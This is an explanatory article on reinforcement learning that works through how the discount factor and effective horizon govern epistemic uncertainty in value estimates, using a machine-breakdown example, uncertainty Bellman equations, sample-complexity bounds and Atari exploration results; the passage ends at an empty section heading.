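# How the discount factor and effective horizon set the size of value uncertainty in reinforcement learning

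## Discounting, horizons and uncertainty about value

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over a long time, so it needs to estimate what each choice will bring many steps later. With little data, that estimate can be much further off than an estimate about the next step alone. How much further off depends largely on a setting called the discount factor.

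### Value and the Bellman equation

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

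The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and keeps to the policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over everything random. A reward t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ. The value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards is usually written Q(s, a). An agent chooses an action by comparing Q across the available actions.

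Nobody computes the infinite sum term by term. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, folds it into one step:

value now = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

A machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after each step. Once broken, it never earns anything again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of the running machine satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, where the second 0.9 is the chance that the machine still runs after a step. This gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

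For larger problems, an algorithm can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly. From a guess of 0, the machine's value goes to 1, then 1.81, then 2.47, gradually approaching 5.26. Chen and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. When γ is close to 1, errors can therefore take many rounds to shrink. For the same reason, an error about a distant state can affect the estimated value of the current one.

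### The effective horizon

Add up the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and the total is 1/(1−γ). If no single reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed that number. Researchers commonly call it the effective horizon, here H. The process itself may never end, but the weights fade, and Chen and colleagues justify the name by noting that H is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward counts for half. Small changes in γ near 1 move it a great deal, as the arithmetic shows:

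| γ | H = 1/(1−γ) | Steps until a reward counts half | Share of total weight beyond step H | Steps until 1% of total weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% | 4,603 |

The fourth column shows that more than a third of the total weight lies beyond H, so H should not be read as a cut-off. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a stricter definition that can serve as one. For a chosen tolerance η, the η-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which the remaining share of weight is at most η. The last column gives this horizon for η = 0.01, which is more than four times H.

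An agent's effective horizon, H, can be much longer than the fixed number of steps it simulates, K. DreamerV3, an agent that learns inside its own model of the environment, uses H = 333 (γ of about 0.997) but imagines trajectories of only K = 15 steps (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). It relies on a learned value estimate to account for rewards after step 15.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" in a different sense, to mean roughly the number of steps of look-ahead search needed to identify the best next action when random play is used to evaluate the steps after that.

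The discount factor γ can change which action is best, as well as rescaling values. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example, a fork whose right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. That branch's discounted return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The left branch has the higher return when γ is very low or very high, and the right branch does in between. A very short-sighted agent misses the gain of 50, while a moderately short-sighted one takes it but underrates the loss that follows. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once γ is above a certain value, which Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the Blackwell discount factor.

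All of this assumes that the agent knows the transition rule and the rewards. Usually it has only estimates.

### Randomness and lack of data

The machine's future reward can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment. Even an owner who knows that the breakdown rate is exactly 10 per cent cannot tell whether this machine will last two steps or forty, and keeping more records would not remove that uncertainty. The value of 5.26 already averages over this randomness.

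Suppose the records are so thin that the breakdown rate could be 5 per cent or 15 per cent, with equal probability. With γ still at 0.9, the value of the machine is then either 6.90 or 4.26. This uncertainty is epistemic, which Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace to limited data about an unknown decision process. The two possible values have a mean of 5.58 and a variance of 1.74. The mean is slightly higher than 5.26, the value at a 10 per cent rate, because lowering the rate to 5 per cent adds more value than raising it to 15 per cent removes.

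The variance of 1.74 measures epistemic uncertainty about an expected sum. It doesn't include the spread of outcomes from one machine to the next, which can be large even when the epistemic uncertainty is zero. An agent that confuses the two may keep gathering data about a coin toss, or treat a noisy but well-understood option as unexplored.

The standard test for epistemic uncertainty is whether it shrinks as data come in. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that whether it shrinks depends on where the data come from. Some epistemic uncertainty remains however many samples come from the same source, but a single sample from another source can remove it. If every record of the machine comes from runs at low speed, another million such records may provide no information about its breakdown rate at high speed. The objection does not overturn the usual definition,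 but it matters a good deal for an agent that must learn from a fixed dataset.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Epistemic uncertainty originates locally, at a state and action where the agent has seen too few rewards or transitions. Local uncertainty, u, is the variance that enters at a single step. In the simplest setting, where each state and action has its own table entry, *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) bounds u by a constant divided by the number of visits.

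A decision now depends on uncertainties at many later steps, so the agent needs a way to carry them back. The uncertainty Bellman equation does for variance what the ordinary one does for value. In its simplest discounted form it reads

U(s) = u(s) + γ² × E[U(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and U is the propagated uncertainty, a variance for the whole long-run estimate. The idea has older roots: O'Donoghue and colleagues credit Sobel's work of 1982 with the observation that the variance and higher moments of the discounted reward obey recursions of this kind. Sobel was concerned with the randomness of the environment, and they apply the idea to the epistemic part.

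The variance is multiplied by γ² because the next state's value is multiplied by γ when it is included in the current state's value. Multiplying an uncertain quantity by γ multiplies its standard deviation by γ and its variance by γ². For example, if the next state's value has a standard deviation of 2 and γ = 0.9, the standard deviation one step earlier is 1.8, and the variance falls from 4 to 3.24, which is 0.81 × 4. Over t steps, the variance is multiplied by γ²ᵗ.

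*Mind Dreamer* (2026) writes this out as a sum over independent shocks and concludes that the shorter horizon of γ² keeps a planner from seeking out distant regions of high variance. The variance weights do add up to 1/(1−γ²), which is about 5.3 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, roughly half of H. But in units of value, a single error t steps away still has weight γᵗ, the same weight as a reward at that distance, so squaring the discount factor gives no extra protection against one large, distant error. Squaring makes a difference when many errors combine.

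Independent errors partly cancel, which adding variances accounts for and adding standard deviations does not. O'Donoghue and colleagues show the difference with a choice between a single uncertain reward and a chain of K smaller ones whose variances add up to the same total. The agent is equally uncertain about both options, but adding standard deviations along the chain makes the longer option look √K times as uncertain, which is more than three times for a chain of ten steps.

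The equation rests on conditions that real tasks often violate. Luis and colleagues state two: the agent's errors about different state-action pairs must be independent, and no state may occur twice in one episode. The machine violates the second condition because its running state recurs at every step, with the same unknown breakdown rate each time. Treating "running at step 1" and "running at step 2" as separate states satisfies that condition but violates the first, because the two states still share one breakdown rate. The shared error doesn't cancel out across steps, so long-run value can be far more uncertain than the sum over independent shocks would suggest.

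Versions of the equation differ in the local term. Luis and colleagues put γ² in front of this term as well, because in their basic setting the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain. An uncertain transition affects reward from the next step onwards, so its effect is already discounted. They also choose the local term so that, under the two conditions, U equals the true variance of the value. In the version by O'Donoghue and colleagues, U is only guaranteed to be an upper bound on that variance.

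### Acting on an uncertain value

Once an agent has both a value estimate and U, it can rank its options by

value − β × √U

The square root converts the variance into units of value, so it can be subtracted from the value estimate. The penalty weight β sets how much uncertainty lowers an option's score, and at β = 0 the agent ignores uncertainty. Choosing by this lowered estimate is called pessimism. Luis and colleagues instead add the uncertainty term, with a weight that can be positive or negative, so one formula covers both pessimism and optimism, in which uncertainty raises an option's score.

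Whether an agent should be optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain values depends on how it gets its data. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns as it acts. Optimism is useful there because if a poorly known option turns out badly, the agent finds out and corrects its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of past records, perhaps from another policy, and cannot try anything before deployment. It therefore cannot correct an overestimate for an action that the records barely cover. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to select these overestimated actions, and pessimism is a standard remedy.

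*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints in training and deployment. The common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost signal, for example 1 whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, and requires the expected discounted sum of costs to stay below a threshold. The discount factor therefore determines how much distant costs count towards that threshold. A unit of cost 50 steps away counts for about 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.6 at γ = 0.99. A stricter formulation limits the cost at every step, without discounting. Neither formulation by itself allows for error in the agent's cost estimates, so a designer concerned about such error has to add a margin for epistemic uncertainty.

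In many of these settings the agent also has a fallback whose value it can treat as known, such as stopping, following a proven baseline policy or asking for help. Suppose the machine's owner has a standing offer of 4 for it. Running the machine has an average value of 5.58, with √U about 1.32. At β = 1 the lowered estimate is 4.26, so the owner keeps the machine. At β = 1.5 it is 3.60, so the owner sells, even though the machine is worth more than 4 at both possible breakdown rates.

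Those figures are for an effective horizon of 10. As γ increases, the expected earnings and the uncertainty about them grow at different rates, while the offer stays at 4. When does the uncertainty about a long plan's reward exceed the expected reward?

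## A single uncertain transition: how value uncertainty grows with the horizon

The answer depends on how fast value and its uncertainty each grow with H. A machine that reliably earns 1 per step has a value of exactly H. Uncertainty about value can grow more slowly than H or considerably faster, depending on whether the agent is unsure about rewards or about transitions, and whether its errors at different steps have a common cause. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from experiments.

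### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the agent knows every transition but has only an estimate of each step's reward, with a standard deviation of σ. An error t steps away contributes γ²ᵗσ² to the variance, and if the errors are independent, these contributions add up:

variance = σ² × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

The standard deviation is therefore σ/√(1−γ²). Since 1−γ² equals (1−γ)(1+γ), and 1+γ is close to 2, this comes to about σ√(H/2).

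Suppose that one miscalibrated meter records all the rewards, so that every step has the same error. The errors then add up without cancelling, with weights 1, γ, γ², …, and the standard deviation of the value is σH. An algorithm that adds standard deviations instead of variances also gets σH when the errors are independent, which overstates the uncertainty, as in the chain example of O'Donoghue and colleagues.

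| γ | H | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.01 between steps | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3σ | 2.5σ | 10σ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1σ | 12.2σ | 100σ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4σ | 102σ | 1,000σ |

The fourth column covers partly correlated errors, since real errors are rarely fully independent or fully shared. If the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the variance is σ² × [(1−ρ)/(1−γ²) + ρ/(1−γ)²]. The first term grows as H and the second as H², so even a small positive ρ makes the shared part dominate at long enough horizons. The two terms are about equal at ρ = 1/(2H), which is 0.005 at H = 100. Assuming independence can therefore do little harm over ten steps but badly underestimate the variance over a thousand.

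When the reward per step is constant, the standard deviation of the value grows no faster than the value itself, even if every step shares the same reward error. If the errors are independent, it grows more slowly than the value. With σ = 1 and a reward of 1 per step, it falls from 23 per cent of the value at H = 10 to 2 per cent at H = 1,000.

### Uncertain transitions

A wrong transition estimate can cause a much larger value error than a wrong reward estimate, because it affects the predicted rewards at every later step instead of just one. If r_max is the largest reward per step, two next states can differ in value by as much as H·r_max. After n observations of the transition, the agent's estimate of the average next value therefore has a standard deviation of at most about H·r_max/√n, and a variance of at most about (H·r_max)²/n.

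O'Donoghue and colleagues build their local uncertainty by replacing every future value with the largest possible one, squaring it, and multiplying by the sum of the variances of the transition probabilities, each divided by its own mean. The resulting bound is easy to compute but crude. For a transition with two possible outcomes, the sum is exactly 1/n, whatever the probabilities are.

With r_max = 1, suppose each future step contributes a local variance of H²/n, discounted by γ² per step. Summing these variances multiplies H²/n by 1/(1−γ²), which is about H/2, so the total variance is about H³/(2n) and the standard deviation grows as H^1.5/√n. Summing the local standard deviations instead, each H/√n and discounted by γ per step, multiplies H/√n by H and gives H²/√n.

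Both calculations allow the future to swing by its full range at every single step. It can't. If one transition settles whether the agent ends up rich or poor, little is left for the later transitions to settle. The law of total variance makes this precise. It splits the variance of a random quantity into two parts: the variance that remains, on average, once some fact is known, and the variance of the average as that fact changes. Let the quantity be the return, meaning the discounted reward that the agent actually collects in one run, and let the fact be the next state. Then, for known rewards,

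variance of the return now = γ² × variance of the next state's value + γ² × expected variance of the return from the next state

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) proves this recursion and uses it to derive a bound. Expanding the recursion over all future steps gives a discounted sum of one-step variances on the right-hand side and the variance of a quantity between 0 and H on the left. That variance cannot exceed H², so the sum cannot exceed H² either. The crude bound allows H² at every step, which adds up to about H³.

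The law describes the environment's randomness, but it also limits epistemic uncertainty, because the average of n observations has 1/n of the variance of one observation. If the agent estimates each transition from n observations and its errors at different steps are independent, the variances of those errors add up to at most H²/n. The standard deviation of the value therefore grows no faster than H/√n.

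What if the errors are not independent? The one-step variances still sum to at most about H² over roughly H steps, so they average H, and each standard deviation averages √H. Add up H of those and the result is H^1.5. Azar and colleagues prove a bound of this order. Leaving constants aside, there are four combinations:

| Local uncertainty | Variances added | Standard deviations added |
|---|---|---|
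| Largest possible at every step | H^1.5/√n | H²/√n |
| Limited by the law of total variance | H/√n | H^1.5/√n |

Variances add when errors are independent, but standard deviations add when every error pushes the value in the same direction, which happens even in the simplest loop.

### One loop, worked through

The earlier machine earns 1 per step, keeps running with probability p and otherwise stops for good. Its value is V = 1/(1−γp). Suppose the agent estimates p from n = 1,000 observed steps of a running machine. We set p equal to γ, so that the machine's expected life equals the effective horizon. The calculation below uses p = γ = 0.99.

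The value is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.3. The estimate of p has a standard deviation of √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000), about 0.00315. The slope of V with respect to p is γ/(1−γp)², which is almost exactly 2,500, so an error of 0.001 in p moves the value by about 2.5. A first-order (tangent-line) approximation gives the value a standard deviation of 2,500 × 0.00315, or about 7.9.

The uncertainty Bellman equation gives a different answer, √U = 0.91. Its local standard deviation is 0.99 × 50.3 × 0.00315 = 0.157, and the local variance is 0.0245. The machine is still running at the next step with probability 0.99, so U = 0.0245 + 0.9801 × 0.99 × U, which gives U = 0.82. With the crude local variance, γ² × 100²/1,000 = 9.8, the same recursion gives U = 330 and √U = 18.2.

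| Standard deviation of the value, n = 1,000 | γ = p = 0.9 | γ = p = 0.99 | γ = p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown p at every visit (first order) | 0.24 | 7.9 | 250 |
| Recursion with independent visits | 0.086 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Recursion with the crude local bound | 0.55 | 18.2 | 577 |
| For comparison: the value itself | 5.26 | 50.3 | 500 |

The first-order figures become less reliable from left to right. At 0.99, raising p by one standard deviation increases the value to 59.6, while lowering it by one standard deviation reduces the value to 43.5, so the uncertainty is already asymmetric. At 0.999, a sample of 1,000 steps contains one breakdown on average but has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. An agent that sees no breakdown and uses the observed frequency as its estimate concludes that the machine will run forever and is worth 1,000.

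The recursion gives a value far below 7.9 because it treats the errors at each visit as independent, and independent errors mostly cancel. But the agent uses a single estimate of p, which is off by the same amount at every visit, so its errors do not cancel.

The recursion understates the uncertainty because it in effect treats each observed step as a complete run. A thousand steps at a breakdown rate of 1 per cent contain about ten breakdowns, so the agent has seen roughly ten complete runs. The return from a single run has a standard deviation of 28.7. Averaging 1,000 runs would reduce this to 28.7/√1,000 = 0.91, which is exactly the recursion's figure. Averaging ten gives 9.1, which is much closer to the true uncertainty.

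Adding standard deviations gives the right answer for the loop, although it overstates uncertainty along a chain of unrelated rewards. Summing the local standard deviation of 0.157 over all future visits gives 0.157/(1 − 0.9801) = 7.9.

A tighter recursion gives a worse estimate here. The figure of 0.91 comes from Zhou and colleagues' (2020) version of the equation, which Luis and colleagues show is an upper bound under their two conditions. Luis and colleagues' own equation is exact under those conditions and gives 0.79. They say that requiring no state to recur is not restrictive, because time-stamped copies of each state remove the loops, but the copies of the running machine still share one p.

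The crude bound is 2.3 times too high in all three columns, while the independent recursion is too low by factors of 2.7, 8.7 and 27. The crude bound adds variances, which is wrong for a shared error, but it compensates by overestimating the local term. It also happens to grow with the correct power of H for the loop, 1.5. A designer who wants a cautious agent may do better with the crude bound than with a sharper equation whose conditions the task violates, though the bound could be far more than 2.3 times too high in a task where errors are independent.

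### From uncertainty to data

The value error in the loop scales as H^1.5/√n, so an agent needs about H³/ε² observations to reduce it to ε. A horizon ten times as long takes a thousand times as many observations to reach the same absolute error. If the agent can tolerate an error that is a fixed percentage of H, ε grows with H, and the number of observations rises only tenfold.

The H³ scaling is a well-known result. Azar and colleagues studied learning with a generative model, a simulator that returns a fresh next state for any state and action. Before their work, the best guarantee for estimating optimal values required samples proportional to H⁴, while the best lower bound, the number below which no algorithm can succeed, was proportional to H². They proved that both bounds scale as H³, multiplied by the number of state-action pairs and a logarithmic factor. They lowered the upper bound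 using the law of total variance and raised the lower bound using a harder test problem, built from states that return to themselves with high probability, because a small error in such a loop feeds back into itself repeatedly. Their loop is slightly more likely to continue at each step than the one above, with p set at about 0.9966 when γ = 0.99. This very nearly maximises the uncertainty for a given γ, and with 1,000 observations it gives a standard deviation of 10.2 on a value of 75.

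Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, use a similar construction, and a numerical example shows why no algorithm can avoid the difficulty. Each machine has several settings. Most keep it running with probability γ, one hidden setting raises that probability by (1−γ)²ε, and a baseline setting lies halfway between. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the probabilities for the ordinary and hidden settings are 0.99 and 0.991, which give values of 50.3 and 52.9. To find the better setting, the learner must distinguish a breakdown rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. In 10,000 trials it can expect 100 breakdowns with one and 90 with the other, but chance alone moves such a count by about 10. So H³/ε² trials, here 10,000, are barely enough.

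Zurek and Chen report gaps in the 2013 journal version's proof of the older lower bound. The proof considers only learners that estimate each pair's value from that pair's own data, but several pairs in the test problems share a parameter, so data about one are informative about another. It also treats certain errors as independent when a learner that chooses its samples adaptively can make them dependent. The 2012 paper relies on the same two steps. The H³ scaling still holds. Zurek and Chen give a new proof of it for learners that fix their sample sizes in advance, and they cite a 2020 result by Feng and colleagues that gives H³ for adaptive learners too, with a smaller logarithmic factor.

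The most basic method estimates the transition probabilities from the samples, then solves the estimated model as if it were true. Zurek and Chen show that this method meets the bound up to a constant for any ε up to H, the largest error possible. The 2013 guarantee for learned policies covered only errors up to √(H/S), where S is the number of states. With H = 100 and 100 states, it applied only to errors of at most 1 on values of up to 100, so it did not cover agents with little data. Work in between widened the range, but its guarantees had extra logarithmic factors.

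These constants are of little practical use. With two state-action pairs, H = 100, ε = 10 and 95 per cent confidence, Zurek and Chen's theorem requires about 88 million observations per pair. In the loop, about 2,500 are enough for a standard deviation of 5. This gap is not a flaw in the theorem, which has to hold for every problem at once and whose constants Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise. But the results are better evidence of how data requirements scale than of how much data a given agent needs.

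*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews offline estimation of a policy's value from n recorded episodes of K steps each, made under a different policy. When states and actions are finite and each step has its own transition probabilities, the best estimators have a squared error proportional to K²/n, multiplied by a coverage factor that is large when the evaluated policy often visits states that are rare in the records. The error itself is therefore proportional to K/√n, the rate for independent errors. Independence is justified here because the learner estimates each step's probabilities from separate data.

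The difference between K² and H³ is largely one of units. Since n episodes contain nK transitions, K²/n equals K³ divided by the number of transitions.

Yin and colleagues also show that a classical argument called the simulation lemma gives a loose error bound. It multiplies the largest error in the transition probabilities by K², which gives a squared-error bound of order K⁴/n for an estimator that achieves K²/n. They also show that ordinary importance sampling, which reweights whole recorded episodes to correct for the difference between the two policies, does much worse than this estimator, with a variance that can grow exponentially in K. If the old policy took the intended action half the time at each of 20 steps, only about one episode in a million follows the intended policy throughout, and the estimate has to give that episode a weight of about a million.

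Errors can also share a cause when no state recurs. An agent that describes states by features, such as position and speed, uses the same few parameters for every state. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) compares the K³ episodes needed in the tabular case with K⁴ for a well-known method with linear features, and attributes the extra factor of K to correlated errors across states that share features. This explanation is consistent with how shared errors add up, but K⁴ is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it does not prove that the task itself is harder. Such correlations are at least as plausible in neural networks, which share nearly all their parameters between states.

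### Breakdowns that can be repaired

The H³ rate describes a worst case, and many tasks are easier. *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning* (2019) derives guarantees that depend on the particular problem and shows that they improve on the worst-case bounds in a process with only three states.

The loop's value uncertainty reaches H^1.5 only because p rises with γ. If p stays at 0.99 while γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the value rises from 50.3 to 91.0 and its standard deviation from 7.9 to 26.0. As γ approaches 1, they approach 100 and 31.5. Once the horizon is much longer than the machine's life, extending it further adds hardly any reward or uncertainty.

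Now suppose a broken machine has a 10 per cent chance of being repaired at each step, and the agent knows that rate. Its information about breakdowns is unchanged, with 1,000 observations and an estimate of p = 0.99.

| p = 0.99, n = 1,000 | Value at H = 100 | Standard deviation | Value at H = 1,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown is final | 50.3 | 7.9 (16%) | 91.0 | 26.0 (29%) |
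| Repair chance of 10% per step | 91.7 | 2.4 (2.6%) | 910 | 25.8 (2.8%) |

With repairs, the uncertainty grows almost in proportion to the value. A breakdown now lowers the value by a limited amount, about 8 or 9 units at either horizon, whereas a final breakdown removes all the remaining value. The agent still uses one uncertain p at every visit, so the errors are as strongly shared as before, but each one is smaller.

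Zurek and Chen prove a general result of this kind, a refined bound that replaces one of the three factors of H with the span of the optimal value function, which is the difference in value between the best and worst states. If the span stays fixed as γ rises, the required data grow as H² instead of H³, and the error grows as H/√n instead of H^1.5/√n. So when uncertainty grows faster than value as the horizon lengthens, it is usually because some uncertain event has consequences that last about as long as the horizon.

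### When a longer horizon makes an agent timid

A pessimistic agent compares lowered estimates, value − β√U. Suppose the value is aH, for a steady reward of a per step, and √U is cHᵏ/√n for some constant c and some power k. The lowered estimate is then

H × (a − βc × Hᵏ⁻¹/√n)

If k = 1, H drops out of the bracket, so a longer horizon changes the size of the estimate but not its sign. If k is below 1, the penalty shrinks relative to the value as the horizon grows, and the agent becomes bolder. If k is above 1, the penalty grows faster than the value and eventually exceeds it for any β above zero.

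In the loop with p = γ, β = 1 and n = 1,000, the choice of penalty decides when that happens:

| Penalty based on | Share of value at H = 100 | Horizon at which penalty equals value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent visits | 2% | never |
| One unknown p at every visit | 16% | about 4,000 |
| Crude local bound, variances added | 36% | about 750 |
| Crude local bound, standard deviations added | 313% | about 33 |

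The figure of 4,000 is only a rough guide, since at that horizon 1,000 observations would contain an average of 0.25 breakdowns and the first-order calculation no longer holds. The difference between agents matters more than the exact figure. With the same data about the same machine, one agent gives up at a horizon of 33 and another never does. An agent that becomes more cautious as γ rises may be responding to real uncertainty about the machine, or only to the way its designer combined the errors.

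The threshold of k = 1 assumes that the agent earns reward at a steady rate. If the agent is instead working towards a single reward, the value approaches a fixed limit as γ rises, and any penalty that grows without bound will overtake it, even one that grows only as √H. In general, the penalty has to grow faster than the reward at stake to overtake it.

Growing value uncertainty does not necessarily change the agent's decision, which depends on differences between options. If two machines are worth 50 and 47, each with √U = 8, the agent prefers the first at β = 0, 1 and 5 because the penalty β√U lowers both values equally. A fallback with a known value of 45 has no penalty, so the agent prefers the first machine to the fallback at β = 0 but prefers the fallback at β = 1, where the first machine's penalized value is 42.

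The choice also depends on the kind of fallback. A one-off offer of 4 for the machine becomes less attractive as the horizon grows, because the lowered estimate of the machine's value rises from 5.0 at H = 10 to 42.4 at H = 100 (with p = γ, n = 1,000 and β = 1). A fallback that pays a guaranteed 0.45 per step is worth 4.5, 45 and 450 at horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000, against lowered estimates of 5.0, 42.4 and 250. The owner therefore keeps the machine at the shortest horizon and takes the fallback at the other two, although the machine's expected value is higher than the fallback's at all three. With more data, the owner would keep the machine at the longer horizons too, and the number of observations needed for this grows roughly in proportion to H.

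A pessimistic agent can also fall back on stopping early. If it subtracts the same penalty b at every step, as pessimistic value iteration can do when the data cover all actions equally well, it lowers the estimated value of every plan that runs indefinitely by bH. Those plans keep the same ranking, but a plan that ends early avoids most of the deduction. If b is fixed and smaller than the average reward per step, continuing is worthwhile at every horizon. But if b comes from the crude bound, it equals βH/√n and grows with the horizon, so the agent prefers to stop once H exceeds √n/β times the average reward per step.

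## Uncertainty Bellman equations in trained agents: Atari and QU-SAC

In 2018, O'Donoghue and colleagues built an uncertainty Bellman equation into an agent that plays Atari games, which made the choice between adding variances and adding standard deviations a practical matter for large trained agents. They used the equation for exploration, so uncertainty raised an option's score, whereas in a pessimistic agent it lowers the score. If the uncertainty term is too large for long plans, an exploring agent wastes time on them and a pessimistic agent avoids them.

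### A chain of ten small rewards

O'Donoghue and colleagues first tried the equation on the two-action problem mentioned earlier, where one action leads to a single uncertain reward and the other to a chain of K smaller ones with the same total variance. After n tries of each action, both value estimates have a standard deviation of σ/√n. Many exploration methods instead give each state a bonus proportional to the local standard deviation, and these bonuses add up to σ√(K/n) along the chain.

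With σ = 1, ten states and ten tries of each action, the true standard deviation is 0.32 for both. The bonus for the single reward is also 0.32, but the chain's bonuses add up to 1.0, which is √10 (about 3.2) times the true standard deviation. The agent has to try the chain 100 times before the chain's total bonus falls to 0.32. A pessimistic agent that added standard deviations like this, with β = 1, would deduct 1.0 from the chain and 0.32 from the single reward, so it could reject a chain worth up to 0.68 more than the single reward.

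In the experiment, the single reward had a mean of 1 and the ten-state chain had a mean of 0, with results averaged over 500 random seeds. One agent combined the uncertainty Bellman equation with Thompson sampling. It added a random draw, scaled by √U, to each value estimate and took the action with the highest total. The other agent added the summed bonus, multiplied by a tuned weight and the logarithm of the number of episodes. This bonus agent took much longer to settle on the better action and lost far more reward. Tuning the weight could not fix this, because the weight multiplies both bonuses and the chain's stays 3.2 times as large as the other. But one agent explored with random draws and the other with a fixed bonus, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from adding standard deviations.

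### The horizon enters twice

Only the rewards are uncertain in the chain. When transitions are uncertain too, the horizon enters the calculation in a second place. For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, O'Donoghue and colleagues bound the local uncertainty by

u ≤ (σᵣ² + S × Q_max²)/n

where σᵣ² is the variance of the reward noise, S is the number of possible next states and Q_max is K times the largest reward. The recursion then adds up K of these terms. K therefore counts twice through the squared Q_max and once more through the sum, which is where the H^1.5 growth of the crude bound comes from.

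Suppose the agent has visited every state-action pair 100 times, each action has two possible next states, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and σᵣ = 1. At K = 10, the reward part of u is 0.01 and the transition part is 2. Over ten steps, u adds up to about 20, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5. At K = 100, the transition part is 200 per step and the total is 20,000, which gives a standard deviation of 141. The bound is useless at that horizon, because the value lies between −100 and 100 and so its standard deviation can't exceed 100.

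The Atari agent extends DQN, a neural network that estimates Q from screen images. It rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so it has no visit counts to divide by and does not use this bound. Instead, O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate an inverse count from the network's last layer of features. This estimate is small when the agent has often taken the same action in situations with similar features. A second output of the network learns U, with the estimated inverse count plus γ² times the next U as its target. The agent then multiplies √U by a weight of 0.01, chosen by a sweep and kept the same for all games.

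That weight serves the same purpose as Q_max√S in the bound. The original DQN used γ = 0.99. If the new agent kept that setting, H would be 100. With rewards of at most 1, Q_max would also be 100, and the tuned weight would be 10,000 times smaller than Q_max. The comparison is rough because the estimated counts depend on the scale of the network's features. Still, such a large gap suggests that the theoretical term would have outweighed the rewards.

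### Fifty-seven games

O'Donoghue and colleagues report that their exploration rule improved on DQN in 51 of 57 Atari games. Standard DQN explores ε-greedily, usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The researchers compared four agents after 200 million frames, with three seeds per game. One agent adds the square root of the local uncertainty estimate to each reward, so it accumulates standard deviations.

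| Agent | Median score (human = 100) | Mean score | Games above human level | Games with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with ε-greedy exploration | 79 | 689 | 21 | 1 |
| DQN with a bonus added to each reward | 77 | 473 | 24 | 7 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 1-step updates | 95 | 776 | 26 | 14 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 440 | 35 | 32 |

Three games were ties. The agent with the highest median score has the lowest mean because scores on one game, Atlantis, are so large that they dominate the means. Each agent's scores come from its best evaluation period, which inflates the results for all four agents and probably inflates them most for erratic ones.

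The last two agents differ only in how fast uncertainty travels back. With 1-step updates, information about an unfamiliar screen moves back one step at a time. The 150-step agent accumulates uncertainty over 150 steps before each update, although its value estimates still use single steps. Its median score is a third higher. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must complete a long sequence of moves before it scores, the 1-step agent learned to collect about 500 points. The 150-step agent reached about 3,000 after 500 million frames, with the weight raised to 0.016.

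The bonus agent's result is weaker evidence against adding standard deviations than it looks. A sweep also set this agent's weight, at 0.1. If the whole future is equally unfamiliar and γ = 0.99, its bonuses add up to 10 local standard deviations. The uncertainty Bellman agent's typical random adjustment is 0.07 local standard deviations, about 140 times smaller. The bonus agent also kept ε-greedy exploration. The guarantees behind the equation don't cover the Atari agents, because game states can recur, the policy changes while the network is learning its uncertainty, and the local term is an approximation. O'Donoghue and colleagues say this puts the method "firmly in the territory of heuristic".

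### A sharper equation and its tests

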